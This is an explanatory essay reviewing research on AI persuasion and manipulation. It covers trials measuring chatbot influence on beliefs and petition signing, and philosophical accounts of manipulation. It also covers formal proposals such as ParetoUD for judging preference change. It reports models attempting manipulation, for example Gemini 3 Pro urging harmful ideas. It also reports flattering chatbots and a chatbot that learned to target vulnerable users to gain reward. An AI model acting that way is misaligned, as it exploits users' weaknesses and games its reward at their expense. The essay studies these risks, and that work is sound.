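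In the policy studies, another language model checked each reply for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies when the researchers had asked for them and 8.8% when they hadn't. But the two versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their beliefs, signed a petition or gave money. Both versions changed more people's beliefs and got more people to sign than the cards did. In the other areas, explicit instructions to manipulate did increase the AI's influence on some outcomes. For example, more people switched their preferred health supplement.

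How often a model uses manipulative tactics therefore doesn't reliably predict how well they work. Some tactics may backfire, since people were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt. But that is only a correlation, and Gemini may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

The tendency to attempt manipulation can also change quickly from one model to the next. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked models to persuade people to accept clearly harmful ideas, such as committing violence. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried. Gemini 3 Pro nearly always did, although its predecessor had tried only 35% of the time. These differences did not depend on how much the models knew about individuals. The near-zero rates for the OpenAI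 and Anthropic models show that developers can greatly reduce the tendency.

A model that attempts manipulation more often could also be better at it. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro attempted manipulation more often than earlier models, but found no evidence that it succeeded more often. Kowal and colleagues object that the average odds of changing someone's beliefs had roughly doubled, and that the test had too few participants to show whether the increase was real. The objection is fair because a test too small to detect a doubling provides little reassurance.

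### Why the results on tailoring differ

Some of the disagreement may come from message length. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, GPT-4 was told to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so choosing the right argument mattered. Suppose there are ten arguments for a policy and only one would persuade Alice. If a chatbot has room for one argument and knows nothing about her, it has a 10% chance of picking the right one, so a profile that doubled this chance would be valuable. If it has room for all ten, it can include the right one without a profile.

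Hackenburg and colleagues mention this as one possible reason why more claims persuade more people, but they can't tell it apart from other reasons using their data. For example, people may take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case. If the reason they mention is right, tailoring should matter more for adverts, headlines and notifications than for long conversations. Matz and colleagues' results with short messages fit this idea.

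The profiles in these trials also contained little detail. Knowing that someone is a 40-year-old graduate who votes Labour reveals little about which argument will persuade them. A system that had read a year of their messages might be able to infer who they trust, what they are ashamed of and when they are too tired to argue.

The untailored chatbots could still respond to what the person wrote, so the trials measured only what a profile adds to what people reveal as they talk. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Some of that gain may come from adapting to the person's replies, and a ban on stored profiles wouldn't prevent that adaptation.

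Another difficulty is that most of these trials measured what people said they believed rather than what they did. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults about real petitions and charities. Talking to a persuasive chatbot raised the share who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. But in the first experiment, a chatbot version's effect on opinions was almost unrelated to its effect on signatures (the correlation across 15 versions was 0.05). In the second, the information-heavy approach that changed opinions most was the least effective of eight at getting signatures.

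So the small gain from tailoring in the 2025 experiments could be larger or smaller when the outcome is what people do. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial of personal advice, people were only slightly more likely to follow a chatbot's advice when it had their personal details, which hints that the effect on actions is modest. But those people had asked for advice, and they reported their own behaviour.

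Personal data can also help a system choose whom to influence, and an effect averaged over everyone won't show this advantage. In the petition experiments, opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. A campaign that knew who its supporters were could get more signatures from the same number of conversations with the same message. Sabour and colleagues found that people with lower self-esteem were more likely to shift to harmful purchases, so a dishonest seller might want to identify them.

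The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users is an extreme case. Recognising the few users who would reward harmful encouragement let the chatbot gain more reward by targeting them, but didn't make the encouragement much stronger. Limits on personal data would be more useful against this kind of targeting than the 0.43-point figure suggests, provided the chatbot couldn't identify vulnerable users from the conversation itself.

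### Months of memory

All the persuasion trials above tested brief encounters, and none trained a model on one person's reactions over time. Hackenburg and colleagues call for research on whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects. Akbulut and colleagues leave the study of highly personalised manipulation of vulnerable people to later work. The longer studies of friendly chatbots and relationship advice lasted days or weeks and measured attachment and well-being, not whether a chatbot could achieve a hidden goal.

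An assistant that remembers a user for months has advantages over a stranger. It can avoid an argument that failed before, return to a subject after bad news, and benefit from trust it has earned by being useful. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that text messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective, so an AI system's advantage over strangers in persuasion might not extend to friends. If people come to treat an assistant as a friend, it may gain some of a friend's influence.

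A trial could test this by giving every participant an assistant for six months and having all the assistants promote the same harmless cause, such as a petition. The participants would be divided at random into four groups:

1. The assistant forgets everything after each conversation.
2. The assistant remembers earlier conversations.
3. The assistant remembers, and also learns from this person's reactions which replies are most likely to persuade them.
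4. The assistant remembers, but chooses its replies with a model that learned from a different participant's reactions.

Comparing the first two groups would show what memory adds, and comparing the last two would show whether learning from the particular person helps more than learning from someone else. The researchers should count signatures instead of asking for opinions, and check months later whether people still support the cause. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55% in the share of people who sign, they would need about 1,560 people in each group, or about 6,250 in total, plus extra to cover dropouts. That is far fewer than took part in the 2025 persuasion experiments, though each person would have to stay in the study much longer.

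If memory made an assistant no more persuasive, deleting old conversations would protect people's privacy but do little to stop the assistant from persuading them. If an assistant became more persuasive only by learning from the person's own reactions, lawmakers could forbid that and still let assistants remember that someone is vegetarian. The trial would be less informative about harmful goals, since people may resist a dangerous suggestion more than a request to sign a petition, and researchers can't ethically spend six months trying to ruin someone's finances.

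Chatbot companies could compare the first two groups more easily than anyone else, because many of their products already have a memory that users can switch off. They would have to assign the setting at random, with users' consent. Letting users choose it would make the comparison misleading, since those who turn memory off may already be warier of what a chatbot tells them.

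## Can unwanted influence be told apart from help?

Measuring how much an assistant influenced someone would not show whether it had manipulated or helped them. Teachers change what their pupils care about and therapists change how their clients think, and most people are glad they do. A rule against all influence would forbid this work, and a narrower rule against manipulation needs a way to distinguish manipulation from help.

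The positions differ on whether anyone can tell unwanted influence from help. Designers who aim at welfare or considered values want a system to change people for the better, so they need a test that separates Diana's exercise trainer from the feed that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Enforcing the European ban on manipulation also requires such a test. Garrabrant saw no hope of telling whether a system that thinks about people is manipulating or serving them, so he preferred that it not think about them at all. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt hoped to avoid the question by giving a system no reason to push people in any direction. A better test would weaken the case for both of these precautions.

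### What philosophers mean by manipulation

Most philosophers place manipulation somewhere between giving people reasons and forcing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last updated March 2026) gives the example of Irving, who wants to change Tonya's plans. He could make her feel guilty, exaggerate the advantages of his own plan, nag her, threaten to sulk or make her doubt her judgement. People often call all of these tactics manipulation, but it is hard to say what they have in common.

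*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions, in ways the person doesn't notice and couldn't easily discover. They can do this by lying or by playing on emotions or mental shortcuts. By this definition, a nutrition label isn't manipulative, because it openly helps people think. Putting salads at eye level in a cafeteria so that people take them without thinking probably is manipulative, though the benefit may justify it.

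This account also connects manipulation with privacy, since a manipulator has to know someone's weaknesses to exploit them. Susser and colleagues cite a 2017 newspaper report on internal Facebook documents describing how the company could detect when teenagers felt insecure or worthless. Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements, but didn't deny that it could.

The main objection is that some manipulation is obvious. A teenager who nags a parent for a new phone hides neither the pressure nor the aim. Susser and colleagues suspect that people who openly tempt others or make them feel guilty have usually tried and failed to hide it, so they have only attempted manipulation. That may be true of some guilt trips, but the teenager never tried to hide anything. Another reply, *Autonomy and online manipulation*, argues that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous,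 so critics of a technology can't infer harm from manipulation alone and have to show by experiment that the technology reduces people's autonomy.

Another account is that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers subliminal advertising, if it works, but none of Irving's tactics, since Tonya still thinks about what to do. Taken loosely, to mean any influence that isn't a rational argument, it covers too much. Few people would call it manipulative to put graphic pictures of diseased lungs on cigarette packets or to dress smartly for an interview. Yet most smokers learn nothing new from the pictures, and smart clothes are weak evidence of how someone will do the job.

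The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the decision. On this account the lung pictures aren't manipulative, because fear is a reasonable response to cancer. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls the account the most influential one and grants that it avoids counterexamples that defeated its rivals, but argues that it fails too. Nagging is again a problem, since a parent who gives in may have no false beliefs or misplaced feelings. In 2025, Noggle extended the account to say that pressure works by getting people to make the mistake of acting against their better judgement. Critics doubt that all pressure works this way.

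Noggle's account also leaves open who sets the standard for beliefs and feelings. If the influencer does, a sincere fanatic who frightens people with false claims isn't manipulating them. If the standard is objective, anyone who applies the account to a chatbot has to decide which beliefs are false and which feelings are excessive, and people will dispute the answers on political topics.

Some philosophers have given up on defining manipulation exactly. Shlomo Cohen argued in 2025 that influence can be more or less manipulative, depending on how many typical features of manipulation it has, such as secrecy and the use of someone's weaknesses. Anne Barnhill thinks that for practical purposes it is often better to ask which feature of the influence people object to, and whether they are right to object.

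Many accounts of manipulation require intent, which makes them hard to apply to AI. Suppose an algorithm tries thousands of screen layouts and keeps the ones that make people stay longest. Some of these may work by tricks that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several responses, including dropping the requirement, denying that the algorithm manipulates anyone, and blaming designers who took too little care. Michael Klenk's proposal seems the most useful for engineers. He thinks manipulators don't care whether their methods show people good reasons to do what the manipulators want. A system trained to get clicks fits this description, because it receives the same reward for a click won by a trick as for any other. But a music service that plays someone a catchy song also fits, so the proposal may cover too much.

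### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll, Chan and colleagues follow something like Barnhill's advice. They identify four features that definitions of manipulation draw on and ask how researchers could measure each one in an AI system.

- **Incentive.** The system gets more reward in training if it changes the person. Causal diagrams can reveal this, but a system may ignore an incentive, or pick up manipulative habits without one.
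- **Intent.** The system behaves as if it had worked out how changing the person would help its objective. This doesn't require a mind. Researchers could change the situation so that the influence no longer pays, and see whether the system switches to something that does. Other tests require them to know what the system predicts and wants, which is hard to read from the inside of a language model.
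- **Covertness.** The person doesn't know how the system is trying to change them. Researchers can ask, but people may be mistaken, and the question itself may prompt them to say yes.
- **Harm.** The person is worse off than they would have been without the system. For a news feed, "without the system" could mean a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's feed or no feed at all, and each comparison may give a different answer.

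In one example, a chatbot learns from users' ratings and flatters them. In another, a smoker signs up for an AI coach that earns reward for each week the smoker goes without cigarettes. In a third, a news feed learns from clicks, and one of its users becomes much angrier about politics over a year.

| | Flattering chatbot | Stop-smoking coach | Feed that drifts towards outrage |
|---|---|---|---|
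| Incentive | Yes, if flattery raises ratings | Yes, since changing the user is its job | Yes, if it plans ahead and angry users click more |
| Intent | Likely, if it flatters only users who reward it | Yes | Unclear |
| Covertness | Users see the praise but not why they get it | The aim is open, though some techniques may not be | High |
| Harm | Small in most trials, perhaps serious for some users | None, by the user's own standard | Depends on the comparison |

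The coach has the clearest incentive and the clearest intent, but it is the one people would want. A test based only on incentive and intent would prohibit the coach before the feed. Some researchers accept this kind of result and propose counting all intentional influence as manipulation, whether or not it does harm. Carroll and colleagues object that this would rule out a system that chooses maths exercises to help students learn, which would be useless if it didn't try to change what they know.

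The coach is different because the smoker knows its aim and has agreed to it. Carroll and colleagues argue that someone who is aware of an influence and meaningfully accepts it is being persuaded, not manipulated. But agreeing to an aim doesn't mean agreeing to every method. If the coach invented a statistic about lung cancer, that would be manipulation under Noggle's account, even if the lie saved the smoker's life. A smoker who wants to be frightened could say so at the start, but few people would think to give permission for lies.

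Noggle's account also explains what is wrong with the flattering chatbot, which gives people more confidence in themselves than the facts support. A developer can apply the account without knowing who was right in each quarrel that users describe, by presenting the same quarrel to the chatbot from each side in turn. If the chatbot tells both people that they are entirely in the right, it has misled at least one of them.

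The feed is the hardest case. Every article in it may be true, and anger may be a fair response to each one. If the system plans only one click ahead, the user's drift towards anger could be a side effect. However, Carroll and colleagues point out that the company repeatedly retrains and adjusts such a system, and that keeping the versions that earn the most may favour long-term manipulation even though no version plans for it. Whether the user has been harmed is a political question, since some people would see the anger as an awakening. Covertness is the easiest of the four for the company to reduce. It could tell users what the feed optimises and show them how their reading has changed over the year, without having to decide how angry they ought to be.

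### When a person's own judgements conflict

Simply asking people whether they wanted the influence is an unreliable test, because their answer may depend on whether the system has already changed them.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by the standards of every version of the person that could come about. Formally, no single policy achieves the highest expected total of R_θ for every θ in Θ, where Θ is the set of those versions and R_θ is the scores that version θ gives. Bob's case is ambiguous because ordinary Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy content, while Bob the believer wants to be shown it always. If both versions most wanted the football results, the system could show those and the situation would not be ambiguous.

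In an ambiguous case, designers have to decide whose scores count. They can't decide from the numbers alone, because Diana's case has the same numbers as Bob's and most people would judge the two differently. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives.

| Objective | What it maximises | Appeal | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step's score by the person as they are then | The person living through a moment judges it | Often rewards changing people so that they give higher scores |
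| Final reward | All steps, scored by the person at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Ignores every earlier objection, so influence can pay even over one step |
| Initial reward | All steps, scored by the person at the start | Later changes of mind can't raise the score | Can lock people into their first preferences or make them miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Each step, scored by the preferences they would have had if the system did nothing | People can develop in their own way | Gives up on helping them develop further, and can still reward bad influence |
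| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that leave people's development as it would have been | Rules out influence completely | May leave the system able to do little or nothing |
| Myopic reward | The next step only, scored by the person now | The system can't plan to profit from changing someone | Still allows clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | All steps, scored by one chosen version, such as a well-informed one | Serves the right values, if the designers know them | Someone has to choose the version, and the system may still push the person away from it |
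| ParetoUD | The best policies among those that every version likes at least as much as inaction | No version is worse off overall than without the system | Often permits nothing except inaction |

Path-specific objectives resemble the natural shifts reward, and coherent extrapolated volition is a privileged reward.

### Lock-in and the unhappy poet

Scoring everything by a person's initial preferences can prevent manipulation, because the system gains nothing by making its user easier to please later. This works for Bob if he starts out as his ordinary self. But if he is already a believer when the designers record his preferences, constant conspiracy content scores 1,000 over ten steps and inaction scores −1,000, so the system keeps showing him that content.

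Suppose Bob happens to lose his belief after the fourth step. He would now score another conspiracy video at −100 and inaction at 10. The system still uses the old scores of 100 and −100, so it converts him again. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Asking Bob for his preferences again every year wouldn't necessarily prevent it, because he would probably be a believer when asked and would request more conspiracy videos. Carroll and colleagues also describe Charlie, who has unhealthy habits of thought when a therapy chatbot learns his preferences. The chatbot would then encourage those habits, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

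Judging a system by a person's initial preferences can also reward it for changing that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but never tries if left alone. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then dislike the life and score each step of it at −10, or −1,000 over 100 steps. An assistant that uses his initial preferences ignores those scores and keeps encouraging him to write.

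The natural shifts reward doesn't help Derek. He would have kept his ambition without the assistant, so the assistant would still serve a man who wants to be a poet. Choosing the ambitious Derek as the privileged version doesn't help either.

It isn't obvious that the assistant has wronged Derek. People sometimes choose a hard vocation knowing that they may regret it, and a friend who helped them would not be manipulating them. Carroll and colleagues think it undesirable to keep someone constantly unhappy for the sake of a goal they have given up. The answer may depend on what Derek said beforehand. If he had asked for help becoming a poet even if he came to hate it, the assistant would have a better excuse. Carroll and colleagues admit that their formalism can't state this wish directly, because each version of a person scores what the system does rather than the change from one version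 to another. Alice's request that her assistant refuse her future orders for fast food is a similar wish about her later self.

Designers who want an AI system to serve a person's true preferences, rather than the changing ones, would first have to find them. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could, even if each person has one such set. Designers would have to either correct for all of the person's biases or put the person in an ideal state to judge. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't reveal those biases, and the philosopher Roderick Firth thought that an ideal judge would have to know everything.

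### A rule that every version would accept

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, avoids choosing between versions of the person by letting each one veto a policy. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" if every version that could come about scores it at least as highly as inaction. A policy that influences the person can still pass this test. From the policies that pass, the designers pick one that none of the others can improve on for one version without being worse for another.

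In Bob's case, the rule permits nothing. If the system shows conspiracy content k times in ten steps and otherwise does nothing, ordinary Bob's total is:

−100k + 10(10 − k) = 100 − 110k

Inaction gives him 100, so he vetoes any policy with even one conspiracy video. Believer Bob would much rather have the videos, but he can't overrule the veto. Diana's trainer also fails, because Diana doesn't want the nudge while she's on the couch, so she vetoes it.

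The rule becomes less strict when there is something that every version of Bob likes. Suppose the system can also show documentaries, which ordinary Bob scores at 30 each and believer Bob at 40. Ten documentaries pass because they score 300 and 400, compared with 100 and −1,000 for inaction. But a mixture of nine documentaries and one conspiracy video also passes. Ordinary Bob scores it at 270 − 100 = 170, which is still more than his 100 for inaction, and believer Bob scores it at 360 + 100 = 460. The final choice between policies doesn't exclude the mixture either, because believer Bob prefers it to documentaries alone. A company could therefore get content that ordinary Bob hates past the rule by combining it with enough content that both versions like.

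Designers could close this gap by requiring every version to accept each step separately. But that would forbid anything with an unpleasant start, such as quitting smoking.

The rule also permits fewer policies as a system becomes more persuasive. A weak recommender might change Bob in only one or two ways, while a very persuasive one might turn him into someone who hates everything he now enjoys, and that person would have a veto too. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no policy except inaction passes, developers should ask whether to build the system at all. That is sensible advice for Bob's feed, but it would be a poor reason not to build the stop-smoking coach, which might fail the rule just because the smoker could come to resent it.

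### Judging how the change happened

In *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, Nora Ammann looks at how a change in someone's values came about, rather than comparing the values before and after. She considers a change illegitimate if something seriously impedes the person's ability to direct it themselves and to correct its course along the way.

Suppose one man reads about a conspiracy theory for months, argues with friends who reject it and ends up convinced. Another ends up with the same belief because a feed kept showing him whatever held his attention. Ammann's test would treat these changes differently whether or not the theory is true. She argues that recommender systems often fail the test because users take no active part in the change, and the order of items and the appeal of certain content make it harder for them to reverse it.

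This test has the advantage of not requiring a choice between ordinary Bob and Bob the believer. It also fits the common view of teaching and therapy, where the student or client usually knows what the process is for and can leave. But people don't direct many of the most important changes in their lives. Nobody chooses their upbringing, and new parents often find their priorities have changed in ways they didn't plan and can't reverse. If these changes fail the test, it is too strict, and if they pass, its supporters need to explain why a feed is different.

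Some people also want to give up the power to change course. Alice tells her assistant to refuse her future orders so that she can't change course on a bad evening. Her request seems legitimate because she chose it, but it leaves her with less control later. The two parts of Ammann's test can therefore conflict.

A more worrying problem is that a system can remove people's wish to stop using it while leaving them free to stop. Believer Bob can close the app whenever he likes, but he doesn't want to. To count this as a failure, we would have to determine whether the system used improper means to make him not want to leave, which again requires deciding which means are proper.

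Ammann's essay attributes the danger partly to firms that profit from steering people. A commenter who had worked on the preference-shift experiments objected that even a completely benevolent firm would face the same danger, because nobody can yet specify which changes are legitimate. The commenter also wanted Ammann to distinguish influence that a system's objective rewards from influence that is a side effect. Ammann largely agreed, but replied that the distinction depends on where one draws the system's boundary. A recommender considered alone may have no incentive to change people, while the economic system that uses it does.

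### What would count as progress

Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without having solved these problems. Most of us can tell a good teacher from a cult leader, for example. A useful test for AI would only need to match such judgements reasonably well, and researchers could check whether it does.

They could begin with an agreed set of test cases. A simple design would take one situation, such as the stop-smoking coach, and create 16 versions by including or leaving out each of four features: an incentive, an intent, a hidden method and a harmful result. A large and varied group of people would say which versions they object to, which would show how much each feature matters to them and where they disagree. A proposed definition would fail if it classed the ordinary coach as unwanted influence or the worst version as acceptable. Disagreement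 between countries or political groups would also show where a single rule for everyone would be hard to defend.

Companies could also ask the people affected, both before and after. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that Facebook might ask users how much time they would like to spend on it next month, and that services could ask people later whether they approve of how they have changed. The answers would sort cases like this:

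| | Approves afterwards | Objects afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted the change beforehand | A smoker whose coach succeeds | Derek the poet |
| Didn't want it beforehand | Diana and Bob | A news reader who regrets a year of anger |

The smoker and the news reader are easy to judge. Derek's case calls for a warning before he starts and a way out afterwards. Diana and Bob are in the same cell, so their approval doesn't distinguish their cases. Someone has to look at how each change happened or whether it was good. Researchers could learn a little more by asking people again after some months away from the system, when its influence may have worn off. Carroll and colleagues also warn that a platform may not want to honour a wish to use it less, and that some wishes would be wrong to honour.

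A standard for the process would be the most useful to regulators, provided that outsiders can check it. An auditor could ask:

1. Did the person request the change or agree to it, at a time when the system had not yet influenced them much?
2. Did the system tell them its aim and its main methods?
3. When they asked it to stop, did it stop?
4. Were its factual claims true, as far as the auditor could check?
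5. Did the company choose between versions by how much they changed people, and if so, had those people agreed to that?

An honest stop-smoking coach would pass, and the outrage feed would fail on the first two questions. Diana's trainer would fail if it nudged her against her wishes, but would pass if she had signed up for the nudges earlier, on a day when she felt like exercising. The standard would therefore rule out some help that people would have been glad of later. That seems acceptable, since most of them could still get the help by asking for it in advance.

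An auditor could answer most of these questions from the product's settings, the company's training records and conversations donated by volunteers. This would intrude less on users' privacy than a direct test of harm, which requires estimating what each user would have been like without the system.
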